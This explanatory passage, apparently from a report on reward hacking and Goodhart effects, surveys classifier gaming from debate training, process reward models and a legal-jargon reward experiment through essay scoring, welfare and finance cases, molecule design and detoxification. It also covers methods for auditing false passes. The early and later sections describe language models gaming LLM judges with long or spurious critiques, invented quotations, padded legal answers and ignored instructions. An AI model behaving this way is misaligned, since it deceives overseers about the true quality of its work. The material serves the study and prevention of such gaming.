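
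The critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to gaming the judge unless something restricts the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious criticisms. They attribute the difference to an easier set of problems, which left that critic little to learn about finding real errors.

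Rewards overrode the instructions given to both the critic and the generator. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did so, and behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. When the researchers instead told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

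Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up gaming, since the judge chose solutions for reasons besides correctness. Using numbered steps of limited length lowered the peak and sped up the decline. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic.

The researchers also trained the critic separately, using the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

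The gaming carried over to new problems. Rewards on training problems and new problems stayed fairly close when a judge gave the reward, but the gap was much larger when the reward was based on known answers. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics, perhaps because the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. Training on a fifth of the data made the gaming start sooner.

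These results all concern mathematics, where the final answer is right or wrong. The measurements cover only that answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct even if the reasoning was unsound. When the dispute is about whether a summary is fair, a persuasive bad argument may be harder to tell from a good one. The judge and generator also come from the same family of models. The data and training algorithm are proprietary, so the result is difficult for outsiders to check.

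### Whether a more capable judge helps

Paying for a better judge might help the shop avoid these problems. The debate study by Kenton and colleagues offers perhaps the cleanest evidence for this, because it compares a judge with a weakened version of itself. The weakened judge could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, and the generator gamed it faster. Letting the generator rebut the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the normal judge with one critique, though a rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge. So the judge's ability mattered, and more debate could replace some of it. However, the critic had also learned to invent quotations, and the generator had learned to reply in capital letters.

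More capable models seemed to do better in some of the other tests too. The larger Skywork model resisted strings that fooled the smaller one, and o1 accepted trivial answers less than half as often as GPT-4o.

Within a family of models, though, a larger judge was often worse at rejecting trivial answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes this as an inverse relationship between capability and robustness, but the data are less regular. In the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest false-positive rate in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, but its verdicts hardly agreed with those of human graders. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The mid-sized models combined low rates with good agreement. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that the largest models did badly because they solve the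 problem themselves, which a less capable judge could not do.

The results with the process reward models suggest that a different grader may have different weaknesses rather than fewer. The generator learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions when trained against Skywork, and to write nothing when trained against Qwen. A developer who switched from Skywork to Qwen after spotting the first problem would have encountered the second problem within 100 steps.

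*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has more encouraging results on judges that reason before they answer. Generators trained against judges that did not reason gamed them severely, getting high scores from the training judge but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model used as the gold standard. Generators trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also reached nearly the maximum reward, but their gold-standard scores kept rising too.

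Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The paper takes this as a sign that the generators had found effective ways to earn high rewards. The curves can't show whether these were better ways to answer or tricks that worked on both judges, and the gold model that Gao and colleagues used has the same limitation. Telling them apart would take human graders, or tasks with known answers like the ones in the debate experiment.

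## People and firms that write for a scoring program

A student, a borrower or a company's lawyers can often read the scoring rule, or pay someone who has read it, and then decide whether passing is worth the effort. Training, by contrast, changes a generator only through the rewards its outputs earn.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe this as a game with two moves. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, then a "Contestant" sees it and may change his features before being classified. He changes them only if passing is worth more to him than the money or effort required, and he makes the change that passes with the least of either. The Jury wants to judge people by their original features, so every change counts as gaming. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school. If a school used this to choose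 pupils, parents would soon buy books to get their children admitted and leave them unread in the attic.

### The cheapest way over the cutoff

Suppose applicants have scores between 0 and 1, and the cutoff is 0.7. An applicant has the property if his unaltered score is at least 0.7, and everyone can raise his score by up to 0.1. Applicants who start at 0.7 or higher do nothing. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.7 move to exactly 0.7. Those below 0.6 also do nothing, because they can't reach the cutoff. This leaves no applicants between 0.6 and 0.7 and a cluster at exactly 0.7, which economists call *bunching*.

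Raising the cutoff to 0.8 undoes the damage if everyone adjusts, because only applicants who start at 0.7 or higher can reach it. The table is based on 1,000 applicants whose starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Applicants willing to adjust | Cutoff | Passes | False passes | Applicants with the property who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0.7 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
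| All | 0.8 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.7 | 350 | 50 | 0 |
| Half | 0.8 | 250 | 0 | 50 |

In the last row, an honest applicant at 0.75 who changes nothing passes at the old cutoff but fails at the new one. Applicants at 0.75 who adjust still pass, but they now have to adjust to get a result they used to get without changing anything.

Uneven gaming causes similar trouble in credit scoring. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy model a lender that sets interest rates from an estimated probability of repayment. If every borrower inflates the same figure by the same amount, the lender can restore the model's accuracy by lowering its constant term. When the figure predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender may even do best by giving it extra weight, so that inflating it is worthwhile for every borrower.

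When the interest rate depends on a score, a better score lowers the rate most for the weakest borrowers, so they have the most reason to cheat. Under a fixed cutoff, the weakest applicants have no reason to cheat because cheating would not get them over it.

### Bunching at a Colombian welfare cutoff

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports bunching in the records of a Colombian welfare survey. Interviewers asked households about their circumstances, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban households qualified for benefits such as subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less.

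In the survey's early years, the number of households at each score changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. After local officials learned the scoring formula in 1997, many more households scored just below the cutoff than just above it.

The timing of the break is good evidence that people were changing scores on purpose. An economic slump could have made many families poorer, but it is unlikely to have produced a break exactly at the cutoff. A formula that adds points in lumps can make households cluster at particular scores, but it would have done so from the start.

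It is less clear who manipulated the scores. Families may have lied to the interviewers, but Camacho and Conover suspect the officials, because the break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and a benefit might win a vote. This evidence is weaker than the timing, because it compares municipalities that may differ in other ways. The bunching also doesn't show which households passed falsely, since some of those just below the cutoff really were that poor.

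### Scoring what is expensive to change

A Jury that knows what changes cost can do more than move the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues examine cases where each position has a price, and moving to another position costs the difference. In the book example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free.

Under such costs, two applicants whose starting positions have the same cost can make the same moves, so they pass or fail together under any rule. The Jury therefore loses nothing by scoring applicants on that cost alone and estimating the best cutoff from labelled examples. A feature that people can change at no cost is useless to the Jury, however well it predicted the property in old data. Even the best rule may be poor if the features that are costly to change have little to do with the property.

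Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer loses little by writing a longer message but loses business by removing a web address or phone number, so they set the cost of changing the number of words at a tenth of the cost of changing the number of addresses. They compared their classifier with a *support vector machine*, a standard classifier that here used a weighted sum of features. Theirs was more accurate even with a small amount of gaming, and even when the costs it assumed were wrong. A hybrid of the two often did better still. However, they simulated the spammers' responses by calculating the best reply to each rule, and real spammers may have other tricks or may not try to game the classifier at all.

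When costs do not have this simple structure, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know no efficient method and doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, unless two classes of problem that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't rule out good solutions to particular problems.

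### Effort that improves the property

Some students respond to a test by learning the material, so not every change in response to scoring is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can reward that kind of effort in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*

In their classroom example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to its own mark only. Cheating is then the quickest way to raise either mark alone.

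To match an hour of studying on both marks, though, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The student cheats if all the weight is on the test, but because studying takes less time overall, the teacher can make it the best choice by balancing the two marks. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works.

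If cheating added 5 units an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes. No weighting would then help. In general, the teacher can get the student to put all his effort into studying exactly when

(test gain from studying ÷ test gain from cheating) + (homework gain from studying ÷ homework gain from copying) ≥ 1,

with every gain measured per hour. The two cases give 4/3 and 4/5.

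Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version for any number of activities and features. An evaluator can reward a chosen kind of effort unless some mixture of other activities produces at least the same features with less effort. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can reward the chosen effort, a weighted sum can too.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and that raising a feature can always raise the grade. A fixed cutoff breaks the second assumption, because a student who is sure to pass gains nothing by studying more. The obstacle remains, however, because a student who only wants to pass will cheat if cheating produces the same marks with less effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies this case, modelling people who work just hard enough to pass with reasonably high probability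 and who may misunderstand the classifier or what affects their features.

A scoring rule can also discourage things that are good for people. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's argument that if a child welfare risk score counts a family's past use of food stamps or public housing, families may avoid that help for fear of a high score.

### Rules that change what people do

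Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with outcome performativity*, studies the opposite case from Hardt and colleagues. In this model, people cannot change the signal the classifier uses, but they choose whether to have the property it is meant to detect. For example, an audit may make someone less willing to cheat on their taxes.

In her worked example, people choose whether to comply with a rule. The cost of complying varies between people, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, and a pass is worth 5. The classifier receives a noisy signal that averages 1 for those who comply and 0 for those who don't, again with a standard deviation of 1. If classification had no effect on anyone, about 23% would comply, because their cost of complying is negative.

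Penn calculates that the most accurate ordinary cutoff passes people whose signal is above −0.1, and the most accurate *reversed* cutoff passes people whose signal is below −1.4. The table adds a cutoff of 0.5, where the two signal distributions cross. According to earlier work she cites, this cutoff produces the most compliance. The figures for it, and the precision of all three rules, follow from her assumptions.

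| Who passes | Share who comply | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal above −0.1 | 81% | 79% | 87% |
| Signal above 0.5 | 88% | 69% | 94% |
| Signal below −1.4 | 13% | 80% | 1.5% |

The reversed rule is the most accurate rule possible, although it rewards the people least likely to deserve it. It makes compliance pointless, so nearly everyone stops complying. The classifier then fails nearly everyone, usually correctly. About 7% of people pass, almost all of them wrongly.

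No operator would knowingly choose such a rule. The example matters to operators who tune a classifier for accuracy while it is changing what people do, because worse and more uniform behaviour can raise accuracy. However, the example requires a designer who knows exactly how people will respond, and under other incentives an ordinary cutoff can be the most accurate.

### The challenge to e-rater

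Essay scoring is an example of people writing for a classifier. Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s, distinguished the quality he cared about, which he called a "trin", from its measurable stand-in, a "prox". For example, the proportion of uncommon words was a prox for the trin of good diction.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes ETS's test of how easily people could fool it. The fullest short account is in a bibliography attached to a position statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013), which opposes machine scoring. Writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts wrote essays that they thought e-rater would score too high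 or too low. Human readers and e-rater then scored the essays on the usual six-point scale.

| Essays | Two human readers within one point | A human reader and e-rater within one point |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 ordinary GRE answers | 99% | 93% |
| Essays written to fool e-rater | 92% | 65% |

People agreed with each other somewhat less on these essays, but their agreement with e-rater fell four times as much. E-rater's scores were more often too high than too low. Some essays got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from people because they repeated whole paragraphs, or because they used key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analysing it. Subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions lowered e-rater's scores.

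The writers were experts invited to cheat, so the 65% does not measure how often students fool the program. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater may fail as the only scorer in an important examination. In a later summary under the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human readers without an e-rater score.

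### Nonsense with long words

Flagging repetition did not stop other tricks. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) described a new version of the program with a small set of features and a transparent scoring procedure. Les Perelman, a retired writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent critic of machine scoring, used that description to attack the new version.

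*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how E-Rater scores essays by adding up weighted features, with weights chosen to match human scores. It measures vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and development by the number and length of the paragraphs or similar units. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL in four weekly meetings. It turns one to three keywords into an essay of about 500 words. One of its GRE essays begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

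Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a paid GRE practice site that used e-rater. He lengthened many of them by shuffling together paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords. Sixteen essays got a 6, the highest score, and scores for the 19 pairs ranged from two 4s to two 6s. Fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words. This fits his view that e-rater gives longer essays higher scores, but he doesn't give the lengths of the other 22, so we can't tell whether they were shorter.

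If Perelman is right that meaning is irrelevant to e-rater, a better argument raises none of the features the program measures, so a student can get the same score without putting any effort into the argument. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, no weights on length and vocabulary could then reward students for arguing well.

According to Perelman, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor responded with a detector, reporting in 2018 that e-rater could now flag BABEL essays. He calls this a solution to a problem that does not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an examination room. Students can still memorise long words and pad paragraphs, and a detector trained on BABEL's output may well miss that. The 2016 version of e-rater also still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. It gave them 3s and 4s on what he takes to be the GRE tasks, and almost all 5s on one of the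 tasks he takes to be from an English test for foreign students.

Neither side has shown how much a coached student gains. In a 2014 ETS study, replacing 5% of the words in an essay with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but his own essays went to the other extreme.

In 2012, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. They suggested that coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but partly off topic. Perelman points out that e-rater misses more than half of all errors with "a" and "the", which could also explain the higher scores. Memorising passages would be gaming, while missing those errors would be an ordinary fault in e-rater, and the gap in scores could come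 from either or both.

### What a human reader adds

Test makers' main answer is that e-rater does not decide alone. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, proposed using human readers and e-rater together. The GRE rule that Perelman quotes works as follows:

1. A trained reader scores the essay, and then e-rater does.
2. If the two scores closely agree, the final score is their average.
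3. If they do not, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

A BABEL essay that gets a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from each reader therefore ends with a 1. The practice site lacked this protection, so Perelman's results do not show that nonsense would have earned a high mark in the examination. The human reader limits how far gaming can move a score, but students still have an incentive to try smaller tricks. If padding raises e-rater's score from 3 to 4, the reader gives a 3, and the rule counts that as close agreement, the student gets 3.5 rather than 3.

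Human readers are also imperfect judges of good writing. ETS notes in a research bulletin that little is known about how readers think as they score, and that admissions and licensing tests usually have more than one reader for this reason. NCTE argues that programs match human scores partly because test makers train people to score like programs, for example by telling them to ignore whether the facts are right. If so, close agreement between program and human scores would be weak evidence that either measures good writing.

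People wrote for human readers too. Perelman quotes a 1983 report on placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognised the coaching because they saw many essays together. A program that scores each essay separately would have credited each one for good transitions.

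### Company reports written for sentiment software

Investors use programs to read company reports, and many of these programs count negative words. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, asked whether companies had changed their wording in response. They used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's download logs to estimate how often programs rather than people downloaded each company's annual and quarterly reports. Downloads by programs rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

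Their main test relies on a change in the word lists. Researchers had often used a general list of negative words from Harvard, which includes words such as "tax" and "liability" that are neutral in a company report. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for finance, which soon became a standard tool. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers then reduced their use of words on the new list, relative to negative words on the Harvard list.

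Better business results should have reduced both kinds of negative word, so they are an unlikely explanation. The timing also fits deliberate avoidance, because companies could not avoid the words on a list before it existed. A explanation that is harder to rule out is that companies with many machine readers also had more attentive human analysts, who could have read the 2011 paper themselves.

The change was also stronger among companies that needed outside finance, and so gained more from a favourable reading, and among those at less risk of being sued. This is consistent with companies weighing the benefits against the risks, and is evidence that they adapted their language to the software. They may not have misled anyone, since a report can avoid a listed word and still state the bad news accurately.

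## Measuring how many passes are false

Somebody has to read a company report without the listed words to find out whether it states the bad news plainly or buries it. The two figures an operator usually has, the pass rate and the classifier's test accuracy, don't measure how many passes are false. The pass rate counts genuine and false passes together, so it can rise while precision falls, as it did in the shop. Test accuracy stays the same however the generator changes, because a frozen classifier gives the same test texts the same scores.

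### Auditing passes by hand

The most direct method is to draw passing drafts at random, read them and count the ones that lack the property. If a share q of passes is false, the chance of finding none in n random passes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when q is 0.99%, so an operator who finds no false passes in 300 can be 95% confident that at most about 1% are false. This upper bound is approximately 3/n, so finding no false passes in 100 drafts gives a bound of about 3%, and finding none in 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

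If the audit does turn up false passes, the *Wilson interval* gives the range of plausible values for q. With p as the share found and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n).

Finding 12 false passes in 100 gives an interval of 7% to 20%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], gives 6% to 18%. But when p is 0, its interval has no width, so it shows no uncertainty even if only ten drafts were checked.

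Precision comes slowly. Finding 48 in 400 narrows the interval to between 9% and 16%, so four times the reading only halves the width.

To separate gaming from ordinary error, the shop needs a second audit of passes that the reference model writes for the same emails. Because the emails are the same, a change in the mail can't explain a difference between the models. Suppose the audits find 5 false passes in 100 for the reference model and 12 in 100 for the trained one. If both models had the same true rate of false passes, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time. With 20 and 48 false passes in 400, it would appear less than 0.1% of the time.

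The main audit must sample passes from the optimised generator. In the shop's example, 300 random passes from the reference model would contain about 15 false ones, while 300 from the trained generator would contain about 271. An audit done before or halfway through training is therefore out of date. With best-of-n, the sample should come from the drafts the shop sends.

A sample with no false passes also bounds only the overall false-pass rate, and the rate for one kind of email could be much higher. If replies to one rare kind of email make up 0.5% of passes and are all false, an audit of 300 passes will miss them 22% of the time. A shop that worries most about refunds should sample refund replies separately.

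### Readers who miss what the classifier misses

This arithmetic assumes that readers recognise every false pass they read. If they catch only a share s of false passes and never object to genuine ones, the audit estimates s × q instead of q. Readers who skim, and who are swayed by the same thanks that raise the classifier's score, might catch one padded refusal in ten. If 90% of passes were false, they would report 9%. Reading more drafts would narrow the interval around 9% without correcting the error. If readers who catch half of false passes find none in a sample of 300, the upper bound on q is 2% instead of 1%.

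The shop can estimate s by adding known refusals to the sample without telling the readers. These refusals must resemble the trained generator's output, because a reader who spots crude padding may miss a smoother version. Agreement between readers is weaker evidence that they are right, because two readers can be fooled by the same wording.

Legal writing may be especially exposed to this problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, argue that lay readers take citations, Latin phrases and formal structure as signs of authority whether or not the answer is right. Their experiment rewarded a language model for similar features. The claim is plausible, but they did not test it on lay readers.

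### Three scores for one molecule

A held-out classifier costs less than human readers, but its verdict can be hard to interpret. On Amazon reviews, for instance, BERT accepted many of the noun swaps that had fooled another classifier. A drug design experiment by Renz and others (2019) tried to identify where such classifiers disagree. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the experiment, repeat it and dispute its conclusion in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

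In this field a generator proposes molecules and a classifier predicts whether each is *active*, meaning that it has the wanted effect on a particular protein. Simulations can be more accurate than learned predictors but may cost too much to run, as *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) explains. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take a set of molecules already labelled active or inactive, and split it at random into two halves with the same proportion of actives.
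2. Train a classifier on the first half. Its score is the *optimisation score*.
3. Train a second classifier on the same half, changing only the random seed. Its score is the *model control*.
4. Train a third classifier of the same kind on the other half. Its score is the *data control*.
5. Have a generator search for molecules with a high optimisation score, and record all three scores as it goes.

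Each classifier was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active". The optimisation and model control classifiers were trained on the same data, so if a molecule scores high on the first and low on the second, its high score depends on something peculiar to one trained classifier. A low data control score can also reflect which molecules happened to be in the first half. The difference between the two control scores therefore roughly indicates how much the particular data matter.

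Renz and others used three proteins and three generators: one that mutated and recombined molecules, a neural network that wrote them as text, and a search through a numerical encoding of molecules. The optimisation score climbed, but both control scores ended up lower than it on average and sometimes fell. Renz and others concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the model, the data or both.

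### A gap that existed before the search

Langevin and colleagues checked whether the three classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules, which no generator had optimised. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and added close chemical variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates. On these molecules, the average gap between the optimisation and data control scores grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 at the highest scores. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2.

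They then calculated the control scores to expect if a generator only found molecules with high optimisation scores. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from set-aside molecules with a similar optimisation score. The generated molecules' actual control scores never fell below the resulting 95% range. Renz and others had also found that generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. For two of the three proteins, the top-scoring set-aside molecules also resembled the first half more.

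Langevin and colleagues' test supports only the claim that exploitation remains possible. They say this in places, but sometimes write as if the test showed that the generators exploited nothing. The datasets were small. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so the set-aside tenth held about four actives. Generated EGFR molecules that scored above 0.6 also had no set-aside molecules to be compared with.

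In a second test, they chose tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. One used a more uniform set of molecules for a different protein. The other kept one of the original datasets but used forests with 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training examples at the end of every branch. Neither task showed the large gap. But they also started the generators from the set-aside molecules instead of molecules picked at random from a large database, so the closer starting point may partly explain the improvement.

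It helps an operator to measure the gap before optimisation. Suppose 15% of the reference model's passes fail the operator's held-out classifier, and 40% of the trained generator's do. The first 15 points need no new explanation, because that gap existed before optimisation. The 25-point increase is evidence of gaming only if it remains when the operator compares drafts with similar scores. The original 15% may still contain false passes.

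Good agreement between the scores can also mislead. In the second test, all three scores rose together, but the neural network still proposed molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which chemists would not want in a drug. Classifiers of the same type, trained on the same kind of data, did not detect these flaws.

### Nine molecules in the laboratory

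Chemists can check whether a pass is false by making the molecule and testing it. Persico, Micoli and colleagues did this for the A2A adenosine receptor, a protein that drugs for Parkinson's disease can block, in *Applying Deep-Learning-Driven De Novo Design to Hit Identification* (2026). They used the generator REINVENT. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) lists exploiting the reward as a risk for REINVENT, among other systems.

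The score was an average of up to three parts: a classifier's prediction that the molecule binds strongly, a simulated fit to the receptor, and an estimate of whether it would reach the brain. Molecules that scored above 0.6 passed. The chemists used a series of filters and their own judgement to choose nine of the more than 365,000 passing molecules to make. None of the nine bound. For the classifier, "active" meant an inhibition constant of 100 nanomolar or less (lower means tighter binding), and all nine had constants above 30,000 nanomolar.

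The chemists picked those nine partly because they were practical to make, and all nine shared a central ring, so the result is closer to one failure repeated than to nine separate ones. If the nine had been a random sample, the result would have implied with 95% confidence that at least 72% of passes were false.

The first filter reused the classifier that had supplied the reward, so it could not catch that classifier's mistakes. A later filter required two other models, not used in the reward, to predict strong binding. All nine molecules passed both filters. The two models had also learned from published measurements on the same receptor, which may be why they shared the classifier's error.

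For a second run, Persico and colleagues added a scoring penalty for molecules that lacked a particular pair of hydrogen bonds to the receptor. They made three of the resulting molecules, and all three bound, with constants between 179 and 525 nanomolar. All three are false passes by the classifier's standard of 100 nanomolar, but Persico and colleagues call the run entirely successful, which it was for finding a starting point for a drug. An auditor therefore has to define the property before looking at the results. Even on the looser definition, three successes in a random sample of three would be compatible with a precision of only 37%.

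### Toxicity scores and human ratings

Another check is to collect human ratings at several strengths of optimisation and see whether the ratings move with the score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) did this for methods that make language models less toxic. The usual measure was the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw team that scores texts for toxicity. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers came to rely on such scores because norms differ between cultures, the datasets keep growing, and reading a lot of abuse can harm the raters.

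Here a text passes if its toxicity score is low. DeepMind (2021) reports that human ratings and Perspective scores at first agreed well on high-scoring texts, but this agreement disappeared as the detoxification got stronger. Among texts that scored above 0.75, the average human toxicity rating fell to nearly zero, while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85.

These texts are harmless ones that the classifier flagged, so they are wrongful rejections, not false passes. They can occur without gaming. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. Then 83% of flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.1% and the classifier's error rates stay the same, only 4% of flagged texts are toxic. Human toxicity ratings of flagged texts would fall sharply because detoxification had worked. The comparison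 does show that the score could no longer measure further progress among those texts. Finding false passes would require human ratings of low-scoring texts.

What the models stopped writing is better evidence that they exploited the classifier. Welbl and colleagues found that basic methods improved the automatic scores but made the models worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. DeepMind also reports that some wrongly flagged texts mention identity terms. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace failures of detoxification to spurious correlations in toxicity datasets. If the name of a group raises the score, a model can lower its score by not writing about that group. Someone who audited only the passes would miss this, because no individual text would look wrong.

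All this evidence dates from 2021, so the figures describe the models and scoring service of that time. More recent comparisons of a score with the truth often use tasks with known answers. In the debate experiment, for example, Kenton and colleagues tracked a judge's Matthews correlation coefficient.

### Diagnostics that stop working

In the 2026 legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no questions. They tracked both the reward and correct answers, and added a diagnostic meant to catch gaming. The reward came from a fixed formula, not a learned classifier. The formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right.

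| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average diagnostic score (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

What the subtitle calls "strategic abstention" may just be answers cut off by the token limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens, the instructions put the answer last, and by the end of training its texts used all 256. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that a test with a higher limit would settle it.

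The table also doesn't show that the model's answers got better. The 65.7% comes from about 35 answers, and its Wilson interval of 49% to 79% includes the accuracy expected from guessing. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one correct answer out of five). The experiment was also a single training run.

Sahoo and Shenk designed the diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure how much a text looks like a lawyer's work. After training, nearly all of the 84 texts scored close to the maximum and nearly all were wrong, so the score no longer separated good answers from bad. They call this Goodhart's law acting on the diagnostic itself, and they are partly right, because the diagnostic used the same three features as the reward and in practice measured mostly length, so training pushed it to its ceiling. But a high score was supposed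 to be the warning, and the average did rise, which would have alerted an operator who was watching it. The score would have been almost no help in picking out the bad answers.

A second check failed for a simpler reason, as it tested only whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions passed. For a bare case name, the check required only that each party's name have at least three letters. The most frequent name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk did not look the cases up in a database, so the number of invented ones is unknown.

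Developers can also turn a diagnostic into a target without adding it to the reward, by using it to choose between versions of a generator. Suppose the shop trains twenty versions, each with a true false-pass share of 12%, and audits 100 passes from each. The best-looking version will show about 6 false passes on average, by luck alone. If the shop deploys that version and quotes its audit, it will report about half the true rate. Choosing by a held-out classifier's score has the same effect, and may also favour versions that exploit that classifier's mistakes. Auditing a new random sample of passes from the chosen version, after the choice is final, removes the bias caused by luck.

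## What reduces gaming, and at what cost

If an audit finds too many false passes, the shop can repair the classifier, optimise the generator less heavily against its score, change the cutoff, or stop treating a pass as the final decision.

### Retraining the classifier

The most direct fix is to have people label the generator's current output and retrain the classifier on those labels. If they mark a few hundred refusals padded with "thank you" and "happy" as negative, the classifier will give those words somewhat less weight. Fresh labels helped Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers, and a continually updated classifier made the Amazon generator use "game" much less.

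In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call full retraining of the reward model in every round computationally prohibitive. They instead update only its scoring layer and a small component that reads the generator's internal activations. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0% over the same training algorithm without the updates.

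The method needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as the better one and the lowest-scoring response as the worse one. That may help the reward model follow changes in the generator's style, but it can't correct a confident mistake. If a padded refusal got the top score in the shop, the update would treat it as a good example. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcuts, and conclude that the process needs human preference data from outside the loop.

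### Training against an adversary

Instead of waiting for the generator to find the classifier's mistakes, developers can train a second generator to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Train an adversary to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses, but that another reward model scores very low.
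2. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary response, labelled as the better of the two, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
4. Retrain the target from scratch and attack it again.

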